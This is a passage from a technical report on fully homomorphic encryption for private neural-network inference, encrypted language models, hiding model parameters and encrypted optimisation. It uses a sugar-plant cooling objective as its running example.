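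The cloud can add and multiply packed lists. It can also rotate a list, which moves every entry along by one or more places. Rotation makes matrix products possible. Suppose a layer of a neural network multiplies the encrypted list (5, 6) by the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The cloud multiplies (5, 6) by the diagonal (1, 4) and gets (5, 24). It rotates the list to (6, 5), multiplies by the other diagonal, (2, 3), and gets (12, 15). The sum is (17, 39), the correct product. A table with 100 rows and columns takes 100 such multiplications and 99 rotations, instead of 10,000 multiplications of separate numbers.

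*Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) ranks bootstrapping as the most computationally demanding operation in encrypted language model inference, followed by rotations and multiplications between two ciphertexts. Each rotation needs its own material in the evaluation key, which is one reason these keys are so large.

### Replacing the steps that are not polynomials

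Additions and multiplications can produce only polynomials, but a neural network typically also applies a non-polynomial function between its matrix products, such as the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Designers replace this function with a polynomial that approximates it. For example, 0.5 + 0.197x − 0.004x³ stays within about 0.05 of the sigmoid for x between −5 and 5. But at x = 10, where the sigmoid is almost exactly 1, the polynomial gives −1.53.

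The designer therefore has to know in advance how large the numbers inside the network can get, because the cloud cannot check while the program runs. A polynomial of higher degree fits better over a wider range but uses more levels. The softmax function, which language models use to decide how much weight to give each earlier word, is particularly hard to approximate because it involves exponentials and a division. Lim and colleagues explain that such polynomial approximations often use up the levels and force the cloud to bootstrap.

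TFHE, another FHE scheme, handles non-linear functions without polynomial approximations. It represents values as integers, and its bootstrapping refreshes the ciphertext and looks up the function's value in a table at the same time. Hugging Face's *Towards Encrypted Large Language Models with FHE* notes that these lookups take far longer than the linear steps. Other designs send each non-linear step back to the customer, who decrypts the values, applies the function and encrypts the results again. This reduces the cloud's computation, but the customer has to stay online and do part of the work.

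The same restriction affects ordinary programs. *SoK* (Guan et al., 2026) surveys more than 125 works and concludes that encrypted programs behave fundamentally differently because the machine cannot see its data. If a program contains the instruction "if the tank is above 40 degrees, cool faster", the cloud can't tell which case applies, so it has to compute both and combine them so that only the right result remains. It also can't stop a search once the answer is good enough. It has to run a number of rounds fixed in advance, unless the owner decrypts something along the way.

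### From CryptoNets to HEIR

In *CryptoNets* (2016), Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues at Microsoft and Princeton gave an early demonstration of a neural network that recognised encrypted handwritten digits, with 99% accuracy. To stay within the encryption scheme's limit on successive multiplications, they replaced the network's usual activation function with x². One run took 250 seconds on a single PC and handled 4,096 images, or about 59,000 an hour, but a single image would also have taken 250 seconds.

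Building a system like this meant choosing the packing, the polynomials and the size of the modulus by hand. Google's HEIR, a compiler (a program that translates other programs), automates much of this work. Ali, Choi and colleagues designed it to support all the mainstream encryption techniques (*HEIR*, 2025). Google promoted it in August 2026 as an open-source tool for private AI (Kun, *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption*, 2026).

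Three weeks later, Kun (2026) published running times in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*. The smallest example is a credit-card fraud detector, a three-layer network that takes 82 numbers describing a payment. On one processor thread, the encrypted version took 2 seconds and the ordinary version about 0.5 milliseconds, so encryption made it about 4,000 times slower. Encryption also reduced precision by about two bits, but the prediction stayed the same. The network is shallow enough to run without bootstrapping. These times exclude network delay and the time needed to create and upload each user's keys.

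Larger models took much longer on a single thread. A system for spotting unusual network traffic needed 30 seconds, an advertising recommender 5 minutes, and a ten-layer network that detects a spoken word 20 minutes. They also needed 60 to 90 gigabytes of memory. Without encryption, the recommender takes 10 milliseconds, so encryption makes it about 30,000 times slower.

Kun reports that colleagues have run the encrypted recommender in about half a second on one GPU, which he describes as a 50-fold slowdown. That is a large improvement, but it compares the encrypted model on a GPU with the ordinary one on a CPU, and the slowdown could be greater if both ran on GPUs. For a customer who only needs an answer within a second, the half-second running time matters more than the slowdown.

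The sugar plant's objective is far smaller than any of these models. It needs two levels and no bootstrapping, and a cooling tank can wait a few seconds for its next setting, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. However, the fraud detector encrypts only the customer's data and lets the server read the network's parameters, while the manufacturer wants both encrypted, which takes more computation.

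### Encrypted language models

A language model is harder to run under encryption because it is large and deep. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token passes through dozens of layers. *EncryptedLLM* (2025) ran one pass of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on encrypted data over 200 times faster on a GPU than on a CPU. Lim and colleagues also discuss complete systems such as Thor, Tricycle and Powerformer, but they judge that existing systems "remain far from practical deployment".

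On 30 November 2026, the Belgian company Belfort released Bel-0, which it calls the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data. According to *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026), Bel-0 runs Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. It produces about two tokens a second, more than 20 times as many as the best academic prototype. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives a more exact figure of 1.7 tokens a second.

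*Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026) describes Bel-0, which uses CKKS and encrypts all 32 layers of the model and the choice of each next token. The server therefore never has to send anything back for the user to decrypt partway through. The first token arrives after 4.8 seconds and a 100-token answer takes about a minute, roughly 70 times as long as without encryption. The approximations rarely change the output. In a test on 1,000 prompts, Bel-0 chose a different token from the ordinary model about 85 times in 304,061 tokens (0.028%).

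The cost is harder to determine. Faisal says it is more than 600 times that of an ordinary model, but the figures he quotes, 2,800 tokens per dollar against 5.6 million, give a ratio of 2,000. The 2,800 figure is Belfort's estimate for a future version in which several users share one GPU. The preview serves one user at a time and produces about 6,100 tokens an hour. At that rate, the eight GPUs together would have to cost only about $2.20 an hour to reach 2,800 tokens per dollar.

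The prompt can't exceed 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together can't exceed 513. The model must keep encrypted intermediate results for every token so far in the GPUs' memory. The preview keeps no history, so it handles a follow-up question without the earlier exchange. Network traffic is modest. A request adds about half a megabyte, and sending back a 100-token answer piece by piece raises the total to about 1.4 megabytes.

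The public preview does not keep prompts secret from Belfort. Belfort discloses in its list of limitations that all users of the preview share one secret key and that it has published the seed that generates this key. Anyone who obtains a ciphertext from the preview can therefore decrypt it. For the preview, this contradicts De Poorter's statement that only the user holds the key to read the answer. Faisal adds that the shared key is on Belfort's servers, so Belfort has both the key and the ciphertexts. Belfort tells users to enter only test data.

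The preview uses a shared key because the server needs about 45 gigabytes of evaluation keys for every secret key it works with. For a thousand customers with their own keys, it would need 45 terabytes. Each customer would also have to upload their 45 gigabytes once, and Faisal reports that generating them takes about an hour. Belfort says testers have already run Bel-0 with individual keys and that future releases will generate each customer's key on the customer's own device. The preview is good evidence about speed and accuracy, but a customer who wants secrecy needs the version with individual keys.

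Bel-0 also weakens Pattern Labs and Anthropic's 2025 judgement that FHE was too immature for commercial AI services. The best academic prototype, Sylph, took about 12 seconds per token, while Bel-0 takes about 0.6, which is fast enough to classify documents or summarise records overnight. The judgement still holds for commercial assistants, which use much larger models, accept far longer prompts and serve many people at once. Belfort plans successors with 27 and 70 billion parameters. By 2029, it aims to make running encrypted models in the cloud cheaper than running a model in-house, using specialised chips that do not exist yet.

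### The mathematical problems behind the encryption

This secrecy depends on nobody finding an efficient way to recover the key. For most current FHE schemes, recovering it means solving the learning-with-errors problem, which is to find s given many statements such as "123·s is close to 864". CKKS relies on a version called ring learning with errors, in which polynomials replace the numbers. The polynomials make the scheme faster, but they add regularity that an attacker might exploit.

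These are problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Every possible key corresponds to a grid point. The ciphertexts give the attacker a location that the errors have shifted slightly away from the right point, and he has to find the grid point nearest to it. He could do this by eye in two dimensions, but the best known methods would take far too long in the thousands of dimensions that real schemes use. Faisal gives Bel-0's security level as 128 bits, which means the best known attack would take about 2¹²⁸ steps.

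Nobody has proved that the problem is hard. Confidence in it comes from years of failed attacks, but attacks on some related schemes have succeeded. Two FHE schemes, the 2012 multikey scheme of López-Alt and colleagues and the 2013 scheme used by CryptoNets, relied on a variant of another lattice problem, NTRU, with unusually large moduli. Researchers later found that such large moduli made the problem much easier to solve, and cryptographers stopped using both schemes. Designers have since rebuilt both kinds of system on learning with errors, but anyone who kept the old ciphertexts can still attack them.

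Bootstrapping needs a further assumption. The evaluation key contains an encryption of the secret key under itself, which the usual security proofs do not cover. Cryptographers assume this is safe, and nobody has found an attack on the schemes in use.

Paillier's scheme depends instead on the difficulty of factoring a number n in its public key, which is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor n can read every ciphertext. In September 2026, engineers using AI coding agents broke the public record for factoring such numbers twice within 16 days. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored a number of 862 bits and Stephen Weis of Anthropic one of 896 bits. The previous record, from 2020, was 829 bits. The agents adapted existing software to run on otherwise idle GPUs. Weis concluded that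 many organisations with large GPU fleets could now break 1,024-bit keys.

A cloud operator is such an organisation. The regression system of Nikolaenko and colleagues used 1,024-bit Paillier keys, and a manufacturer that copied those settings today should assume that a determined operator could read its uploads without the key holder's help. NIST rates 1,024-bit numbers at 80 bits of security and 2,048-bit numbers at 112, so factoring the larger size takes roughly four billion times as much work. The factoring records do not make that feasible. They also have no direct bearing on FHE, because breaking it means finding the nearest point of a lattice, which factoring software cannot do.

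On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the newer US post-quantum standards, which NIST designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

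Paillier is secure only if large numbers are hard to factor. Bloomingbit summarised recent Financial Times reporting relevant to this in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). If that reporting is right, the companies have no practical way to factor 2,048-bit numbers, because anyone who could do so could break RSA-2048. Paillier could still be vulnerable, since nobody has proved that factoring is the only way to break it. A large quantum computer could factor such numbers, which is a reason not to use Paillier for secrets that must last for decades.

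The news is mildly reassuring for FHE because the main post-quantum standards for exchanging keys and signing messages also rest on a form of learning with errors, so a general method for solving that problem would have endangered them too. But FHE schemes use much larger moduli relative to their noise, and they publish encryptions of their own keys. An attack could exploit either feature without affecting the standards, just as the attack on the NTRU variant left ordinary NTRU encryption intact. The statement therefore does not settle whether CKKS is safe.

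The announcement could matter to the manufacturer even if its FHE ciphertexts are secure, because the connection to the cloud, the vendor's software updates and the wrapping keys often depend on older algorithms. An attacker who can forge a software update may be able to copy the objective before the manufacturer encrypts it.

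## Can the model's parameters be hidden as well as the data?

Most encrypted neural networks hide only the customer's data. The customer encrypts the input, and the server multiplies it by unencrypted weights (the network's parameters). Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy (2025), in *FHEON*, assume this arrangement because the firm providing the service typically owns or maintains the model. They could have encrypted the weights too, but chose not to in order to keep running times and memory use practical.

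The manufacturer's server, by contrast, belongs to the cloud operator. If the weights are readable, the operator can copy their values, 4 and −12, from memory, even if the manufacturer encrypts every cooling setting.

### One key or two

In *360 Privacy for Machine Learning*, Zama, which makes FHE software, advises against encrypting models, partly because of a problem with keys. If a customer supplies the data and another firm supplies the model, each has its own key, but only the customer should be able to decrypt the result. If both encrypt everything under the customer's key, the customer could also decrypt any model weights it got from the cloud operator.

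Goss and colleagues tried to get around this by building a weaker key that would reveal only whether a result lies in the middle half of its possible range. But the key also revealed the result, to within a small error. Since the evaluation key contains encrypted pieces of the secret key, anyone with the weaker key could read many of those pieces too.

The manufacturer owns both the data and the parameters, so it can encrypt them under one key that never leaves the plant. Two separate owners would have to split the decryption key between them.

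### What encrypted weights cost

In the toy scheme, multiplying an encrypted 2 by an unencrypted 4 raised the error from 3 to 12. If the manufacturer also encrypts the 4, with an error of 2, the product is 203 × 402 = 81,606 under the encryption. After the cloud scales it down, it decrypts to 8 with an error of about 16. As with any product of two ciphertexts, the cloud needs a larger modulus and has to fold the product's third entry into the other two.

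In CKKS, encrypting the weights does not necessarily use more levels than leaving them readable. Weights are usually fractions, which the server turns into whole numbers by scaling them up. After multiplying by a weight, it has to scale the product back down, or "rescale" it, which uses up a level even if the weight is readable.

Rizomiliotis, Diou and colleagues timed the steps separately in *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference* (2022). The table gives their figures for a small CKKS key, where 1 is the time taken by one multiplication by a readable weight.

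| Step | Readable weight | Encrypted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 1 | 2.7 |
| Fold away the third entry | Not needed | 16.1 |
| Rescale | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Total | 8.6 | 26.4 |

Encrypting the weight makes a multiplication take about three times as long if the system needs to rescale, and about 19 times as long if it doesn't. For a whole layer with 2,048 inputs and 128 outputs, the multiplications took 4.1 times as long with rescaling and about 36 times as long without it.

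*Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (2024) reports a comparable gap on GPUs. Multiplying an encrypted 128 × 768 matrix by an unencrypted 768 × 768 matrix took 0.275 seconds. With both matrices encrypted, it took 1.259 seconds, about 4.6 times as long.

Zama writes that multiplying two ciphertexts is orders of magnitude slower than multiplying a ciphertext by a known number. This overstates the difference for CKKS once rescaling is included. It is more plausible for TFHE, the scheme Zama's software uses, because multiplying two ciphertexts there requires table lookups with bootstrapping.

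The gap can be smaller still for very large tables. *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (Bae, Cheon and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that an encrypted table consists of two tables of ordinary numbers, like the first and second entries in the toy scheme. To multiply it by a readable table of weights, the cloud can multiply each of the two by the weights, using the fast software that engineers have refined for ordinary matrix products since the 1970s. If the weights are encrypted too, they also consist of two tables, so the cloud needs four ordinary products. In the paper's measurements, encrypted products of square tables took only 4 to 12 times as long as unencrypted ones. However, the four-product method needs tables with thousands of rows, and it doesn't speed up bootstrapping or the non-linear steps.

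Encrypting the weights also rules out some shortcuts. In *Fiona*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that computing with readable weights takes 51% to 68% of the running time in four published systems. They retrain networks so that all the weights in many groups share one value, +1, −1 or 0, apart from a common scaling factor. The server can then add the encrypted input, subtract it or skip it. This cuts the time for a weighted sum of 64 ciphertexts from 14.16 milliseconds to 0.96, and whole networks ran 1.7 to 2.4 times faster while losing less than 1% in accuracy. But the server has to know which groups to add, subtract or skip, so the method would reveal those weights.

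Memory is another difficulty. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Cerium* that the weights of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 take up 112 terabytes once packed for CKKS. The packing repeats the same weights many times, so Cerium can compress them more than a hundredfold. Encryption adds random numbers to the packed weights, which removes the repetition and stops this compression from working. The owner of a large secret model would need a different packing or a great deal of storage.

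If computation with the weights takes 51% to 68% of the running time and becomes 4.6 times slower, the whole network takes roughly three times as long. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different systems and leave out the lost shortcuts and the extra memory. For the sugar plant's two parameters, the extra time would be negligible.

### Encrypting only part of a model

An owner who has adapted a public model needs to hide only the changes. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which writes the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. For a 768-by-768 table, the thin tables are 768 by 2 and 2 by 768, so the owner encrypts 3,072 numbers instead of 589,824. The server keeps the public weights unencrypted. In a small two-layer language model, this cut the time for one encrypted answer from 61.8 to 42.4 seconds.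 The cloud operator learns which public model the owner started from, but this is often harmless.

Rizomiliotis and colleagues suggest encrypting some of the weights and revealing the rest. They simulated an attacker who fills the gaps with zeros, averages or random numbers. In a network that classifies small colour photographs, hiding 30% of the weights reduced the attacker's accuracy to within two percentage points of random guessing. But in a simpler network that reads handwritten digits, the attacker's accuracy was still 72 points above guessing when a randomly chosen half of the weights was hidden.

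The attacker also had too little data to train the missing weights, but a competitor in the same industry may well have enough. Partial encryption would be a poor choice for the sugar plant, because if the manufacturer revealed the 4 and hid the −12, anyone who learned that f(1) = −10 could work out the −12.

### What the cloud operator still sees

Even when every number is encrypted, the operator can see the order of the operations and so can tell that the plant's objective is quadratic. Peng and colleagues call this order an "execution plan". The model's provider prepares the plan in advance, which specifies when the server rescales or bootstraps, and the server follows the same plan for every input.

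The operator can count a neural network's layers and work out their sizes. It can also get hints about the number of successive multiplications from the size of the modulus, and about how the program packs its data from the rotation keys. Jayashankar and colleagues therefore treat the model's architecture as public, and they leave the size of the input and the number of generated tokens unprotected.

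Revealing a standard neural network's architecture may not matter much. When Rizomiliotis and colleagues encrypted all the weights, an attacker who knew the architecture did no better than guessing. The list of terms in a long objective function is more sensitive.

Customers can also learn the architecture. In *Cheetah* (2020), the customer decrypts intermediate values and carries out the non-linear steps, which reveals the number and shape of the layers. The paper suggests hiding them by padding the tables and adding layers that do nothing, but leaves this for future work.

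A polynomial objective is easy to pad. A quadratic function of ten settings has at most 66 terms, made up of one constant, ten linear terms and 55 squares and products. The manufacturer can encrypt all 66 coefficients, including the zeros. The operator can't tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted −12, so it learns only that the objective is some quadratic in ten variables. If the vendor used the same plan for all its customers, the operator couldn't tell their quadratics apart by their form. Polynomials of up to the fourth degree would have 1,001 coefficients, which is still manageable.

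### Universal circuits

A universal circuit does the same for programs in general. A circuit is a fixed sequence of simple operations, called gates. A universal circuit can run any program up to a certain size, taking the program's description as an additional input. If the owner encrypts that description, the operator runs the program without learning what it does.

The circuit has to hide the operation at each gate. Suppose the gate receives u and v, and let c be an encrypted 0 or 1. The cloud computes

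c·uv + (1 − c)(u + v).

For u = 2 and v = 3, the result is 6 if c is 1 and 5 if c is 0. The cloud always does both calculations and never learns which one gave the result.

It must also hide where u and v come from. A simple method is to multiply every earlier result by an encrypted 0 or 1 and add up the products, so that only the chosen result remains. For a program with 1,000 gates, this takes about a million multiplications. In 1976, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant found a much smaller wiring, whose size grows in proportion to n log n for n gates. For 1,000 gates, it needs tens of thousands of multiplications.

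Under FHE, both the number of operations and the length of the longest chain of them matter. The chain in Valiant's circuit grows with the number of gates, even if the original program could run mostly in parallel, and a long chain requires frequent bootstrapping. Rizomiliotis and colleagues conclude that hiding the architecture is possible in theory but "prohibitively expensive". Even if the architecture were hidden, the operator would see an upper limit on the program's size.

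### Why a program cannot hide itself

All of these methods produce an encrypted answer that somebody has to decrypt. A perfectly obfuscated program would be more convenient, because it would run on any machine without a key and reveal only its answers. Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can obfuscate every program this way.

The proof constructs a program for which scrambling must fail. The program contains two long random passwords and a secret. Given the first password, it returns the second. Given the code of a program, it runs that code on the first password and prints the secret if the result is the second password. A user who can only try inputs and read the answers has practically no chance of guessing a password. But a user who has the scrambled code can enter that code as the input. Because the scrambled code still works like the original, it returns the second password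 when run on the first, and the program prints the secret.

Methods for particular kinds of program remain possible. Goss and colleagues examined one candidate, functional encryption, in which the holder of a special key learns f(x) but nothing else about x. Some versions also hide f. As of their 2020 report, versions that could handle any function needed several minutes and gigabytes of memory for even the simplest functions. Ordinary code obfuscation is much faster, but attackers can reverse many of the tools.

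### What a decrypted result reveals about the function

Standard FHE security protects data from the machine that computes on it, but does not necessarily hide the function from the person who decrypts the result. If the vendor holds the decryption key and receives encrypted results computed with the manufacturer's secret parameters, the manufacturer needs circuit privacy, which means that the key holder learns nothing about the function from decrypting a result beyond the function's output.

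The toy scheme does not have this property. Suppose the key holder encrypts 2 and 3 as before, as (123, 64) and (456, 490), with errors of 3 and −2. To compute w₁·2 + w₂·3 with the secret weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, a server multiplies the first ciphertext by 1 and the second by 2, adds the results modulo 1000, and returns (35, 44).

The key holder computes 44 − 7·35 = −201, which is 799 modulo 1000. This rounds to 800, so the answer is 8 and the error is −1. The error is the same weighted sum applied to the original errors, which the key holder knows because it encrypted the inputs itself. It therefore has two equations:

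2w₁ + 3w₂ = 8

3w₁ − 2w₂ = −1

Their only solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, so one answer has revealed both weights.

The first entry of the ciphertext also leaks the weights. It equals 123w₁ + 456w₂ modulo 1000, and if the weights are whole numbers from 0 to 9, only w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 give 35. Anyone who saw the request and the reply could do this calculation without the key.

Noise can also reveal how deep a computation is. *Fully Homomorphic Image Processing* (2018) describes a customer who carefully chooses the amount of noise in a ciphertext and then checks how corrupted the server's answer is. Since multiplications add most of the noise, the customer may be able to estimate the number of layers in the server's network.

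Common software has often lacked circuit privacy. *Private Collection Matching Protocols* (2022) reports that neither Microsoft's SEAL nor Lattigo provided it. The paper's own system had no defence against the leak either, on the grounds that its functions were complex and the server's data was far too large to fit into the noise. That argument is reasonable for a large database but not for an objective with two parameters.

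Systems that rely on the client's help can reveal even more. In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026), a GPU took 1.86 hours to process one encrypted DNA example, with the client assisting between segments of the network. A client that sees each segment's inputs and outputs can recover that segment's weights by ordinary regression. The paper therefore describes the model's confidentiality as "operational rather than cryptographic".

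### Hiding the traces

The server can disguise the first entry by re-randomising the result, which means adding encryptions of zero to it. The key holder publishes a long list of these, and the server adds a random selection. Adding just one, (700, 902), turns the result (35, 44) into (735, 946), which still decrypts to 8. The first entry no longer equals 123w₁ + 456w₂, and with a long enough list it looks random.

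The error remains small, however, so it can still reveal the weights. The usual remedy is noise flooding, in which the server adds a random error much larger than any the computation could produce. Suppose it picks one between −20 and 20, leaving aside the small error from the encryptions of zero. If the weights are non-negative whole numbers, only the pairs (1, 2) and (4, 0) give the answer 8, and they produce errors of −1 and 12 respectively. If the key holder finds a total error of 16, it can't tell which pair the server used.

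But a total error of −15 is possible only with (1, 2), because the lowest total (4, 0) can give is 12 − 20, or −8. With a flooding range of 41 values, the key holder can rule out (4, 0) in 13 cases out of 41. To reduce that chance to one in a billion, the server would need about 13 billion possible values, and neighbouring messages would have to lie even further apart. The modulus would grow by nearly 30 bits, which slows every operation. *XONN* (2019) estimates that flooding would make the encrypted part of Gazelle, an earlier system for private neural networks, 3 to 3.6 times slower.

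Léo Ducas and Damien Stehlé found a method that needs much less noise. The server bootstraps the result several times, adding a little noise each time, which allows a smaller modulus but requires more computation. In Gazelle's design, the two parties could also decrypt together, so the customer would never see the raw ciphertext.

Noise flooding is proven secure only if the key holder generated its keys honestly and the computation starts from fresh ciphertexts. A malicious key holder could send a specially prepared ciphertext instead. In 2022, *Private Collection Matching Protocols* reported that no mechanism was known to provide circuit privacy against such an attacker.

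The manufacturer needs both re-randomisation and flooding, or an equivalent, if the vendor decrypts the results. Even then, the vendor could work out the parameters from enough decrypted results. If only the manufacturer decrypts the results, it needs none of these measures, because it already knows its own parameters.

### Predicting the properties of secret molecules

*Encrypted machine learning of molecular quantum properties* (Weinreich, von Rudorff and von Lilienfeld, 2022) protects both the model and the query in a realistic application. A company has a model trained on a secret database of molecules, and a customer wants to know the energy that holds a secret molecule together. The customer should learn the prediction but nothing about the database, and the company should learn nothing about the molecule.

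The model uses kernel ridge regression, which compares the new molecule with every molecule in the training set. The prediction is

α₁·exp(−d₁²/2σ²) + α₂·exp(−d₂²/2σ²) + …,

where each d measures how different the new molecule is from one of the training molecules, each α is a secret weight, and σ is a number that both sides know. The company calculates the weights beforehand on its own computer, without encryption. During the prediction, the distances must stay secret too, because a customer who knew them could gradually locate the molecules in the database.

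Weinreich and colleagues chose MASCOT instead of FHE. In this protocol, the two parties split every secret number into random shares. A 2, for example, could become 9 and −7. Each party can add its shares on its own, but multiplication takes some preparation.

To multiply x = 2 by y = 3, the parties need shares of two random numbers, say a = 5 and b = 4, and of their product, 20. They create these by oblivious transfer, so neither party knows the numbers themselves. They then reveal x − a = −3 and y − b = −1 to each other and compute

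20 + (−3)·4 + (−1)·5 + (−3)·(−1) = 6.

The parties use only their shares of 20, 4 and 5, so each ends up with a share of 6. The differences −3 and −1 reveal nothing, because a and b are random and used only once. MASCOT also includes checks that catch a party who cheats.

With enough numerical precision, the encrypted predictions for training sets of up to 8,192 molecules matched the unencrypted ones except for tiny rounding differences. With less precision, one of the two ways of describing a molecule gave much worse results when the training set had 128 or more molecules.

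With 128 training molecules and 18,720 numbers describing each one, the protocol took an hour to make a single prediction. A more compact description, with 351 numbers, took less than half as long but gave less accurate predictions. Weinreich and colleagues estimate that encryption made predictions about a million times more computationally demanding. Most of the time went into exchanging data. With a third kind of description and 512 training molecules, one prediction required about 250 gigabytes of traffic. The tests ran on a local network, so two firms communicating over the internet would probably wait longer.

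They also tested a neural network with a protocol that is secure only if both parties are honest-but-curious. Each prediction took 1.3 seconds, partly because a neural network does not have to compare the new molecule with the whole training set. A plant that adjusts its cooling tanks every few minutes could use the neural network but not the kernel method.

VaultChem offers a tool for similar predictions that does use FHE, but it encrypts only the customer's molecule. The server keeps its model in readable form, as in most encrypted services.

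The kernel method reveals some facts about the model as well. Both parties know the formula and σ. The running time is proportional to the size of the training set, so the customer may be able to guess how many molecules the company has. Weinreich and colleagues suggest adding a random number of duplicates to the training set, which would make each prediction take even longer.

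## Can an optimisation be run without revealing its objective?

An optimisation uses a secret formula repeatedly, with each step depending on the last result, whereas a prediction uses it only once. The cloud can still run an optimisation under encryption, and it needs no help during the run if the objective is as simple as the sugar plant's. But limits on the settings make the task much harder, and many published designs encrypt only part of the objective.

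### Gradient steps on encrypted numbers

Gradient descent starts at any setting and repeatedly moves a little way downhill. The slope of the plant's objective is 4x − 12, so with a step size of 0.1 the rule is

x ← x − 0.1(4x − 12).

Starting from 0, this gives 1.2, 1.92, 2.352, 2.611 and so on, approaching 3. Each step removes 40% of the remaining distance, so the error after ten steps is 3 × 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.018.

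If only the −12 is secret, additively homomorphic encryption is enough. The rule simplifies to x ← 0.6x + 1.2, and the cloud knows the 0.6. Each step multiplies a ciphertext by a known number and adds another ciphertext, which Paillier's scheme allows. Paillier handles only whole numbers, so the cloud keeps one more decimal digit at every step. It computes encryptions of 12, 192 and 2352 for 1.2, 1.92 and 2.352. To get from 192 to 2352, it multiplies by 6 and adds 100 times the encrypted 12. After ten steps the number has eleven digits, and a 2,048-bit key allows about 600. Alexandru and colleagues present this as a simpler case that prepares for their main protocol. The cloud takes all the steps alone and sends only the last ciphertext to the key holder.

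The manufacturer should hold that key, because anyone who decrypts the solution, 3, and knows the parameter 4 can work out the other parameter. The slope is zero at the minimum, so it must be −4 × 3 = −12.

If the 4 is secret too, the cloud has to multiply an encrypted 0.6 by an encrypted x. Paillier can't do this, so the manufacturer needs FHE and has to accept the higher cost of multiplying two ciphertexts. Ten steps take nine such multiplications in a row, because the first step starts from a known 0. Rearranging the calculation shortens the chain. The product

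1.2 × (1 + 0.6)(1 + 0.6²)(1 + 0.6⁴)(1 + 0.6⁸)

equals the result of sixteen steps, 2.999, and uses only four levels. With many settings, however, the 0.6 becomes a large table, and squaring a table takes far more computation than multiplying it by a list.

The step size can also reveal part of the objective. The best choice here is 1/4, which reaches 3 in a single step, but publishing it would reveal the 4. A step of 0.1 would work with any value between 0 and 20 in place of the 4, so publishing it reveals little to the cloud.

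The manufacturer could find the answer by dividing 12 by 4. Encrypted optimisation only makes sense if the problem is too large for the plant's own computer or the vendor has a search method that the plant lacks.

### Deciding when to stop

The cloud can't read the encrypted slope, so the manufacturer has to fix the number of steps beforehand. The manufacturer could instead decrypt the slope after each step and tell the cloud when to stop, but *Cloud-based MPC with Encrypted Data* (Alexandru, Morari and Pappas, 2018) avoids this because the stopping time reveals how far the starting point was from the optimum.

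The leak can be quite precise. Suppose the cloud knows the 4 and the step size, and the manufacturer stops the search once the slope is smaller than 0.08, which means an error below 0.02. If the search stops after ten steps, the cloud can work out that the best setting lies between about 2.0 and 3.3 (or between −3.3 and −2.0, if negative settings are possible). It couldn't work this out if the number of steps were fixed in advance.

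The manufacturer can still check the final answer. After ten steps it decrypts the result, 2.982, and calculates the slope there, −0.07. If that is too steep, it can request another ten steps, but the cloud would learn from the request that the first ten were not enough.

### Why limits are hard

Most real plants have limits. Suppose the cooling setting must not exceed 2. An ordinary program would take the same steps and replace any value above 2 with 2, so the search would go 0, 1.2, 1.92, 2 and stay there.

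This replacement requires a comparison. Encryption adds fresh randomness to every number, so a larger ciphertext doesn't mean a larger message, and the cloud can't tell whether an encrypted 2.352 is larger than an encrypted 2. Additions and multiplications alone can't compute the smaller of two numbers exactly, because they produce only polynomials, whose graphs can't have the sharp corner this function has. Designers therefore have to involve someone who holds a key or accept an approximation.

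### Comparing numbers with the key holder's help

Alexandru and colleagues chose to involve the key holder. The small devices in their design encrypt the −12 and the limits (here 2) under the key holder's public key, while the cloud can read the rest, including the 4. Only the key holder, which they call the target node, receives the answer. The target node may be one of the devices or a separate server.

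The cloud adjusts a penalty μ for exceeding the limit, rather than adjusting the setting directly. For any μ, the best setting minimises 2x² − 12x + μ(x − 2), which gives x = (12 − μ)/4. The cloud raises μ if this setting is above the limit and lowers it if the setting is below, but never lets μ become negative.

With a price of 0, the best setting is 3, which is 1 above the limit. The paper's rule for the step size gives 4 in this example, so the price rises to 4 and the setting falls to 2, which meets the limit. If the limit were 5 instead, the setting of 3 would be 2 below it and the price would drop to −8, which the cloud would have to replace with 0. The cloud must do this without learning whether a correction was needed, since that would reveal whether the limit matters.

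One step goes as follows when the new price is 4:

1. The cloud computes an encryption of 4, using only additions and multiplications by known numbers. The key holder helps to shorten the number, but sees it only with a mask added.
2. The cloud puts the encrypted 4 and an encrypted 0 in random order. Say the 0 comes first.
3. The two parties compare the numbers bit by bit, using a protocol by Damgård, Geisler and Krøigaard. It relies on the fact that, for four-bit numbers a and b, the sum b − a + 16 reaches 16 exactly when a is no larger than b. Here the sum is 20. The key holder learns that the second number is at least as large as the first, but not which of them is the price.
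4. The cloud adds a different random mask to each number, say 517 to the first and 268 to the second, and sends both. The key holder picks the second, which decrypts to 272, and returns a fresh encryption of it. It also returns its choice in encrypted form.
5. The cloud uses the encrypted choice to subtract the right mask, 268, and gets an encryption of 4 without learning which number the key holder picked.

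Both precautions in step 4 are necessary. If the masks were equal, the key holder could subtract one number from the other and learn the size of the price, but not its sign. If the key holder returned the same ciphertext it had received, the cloud would recognise it.

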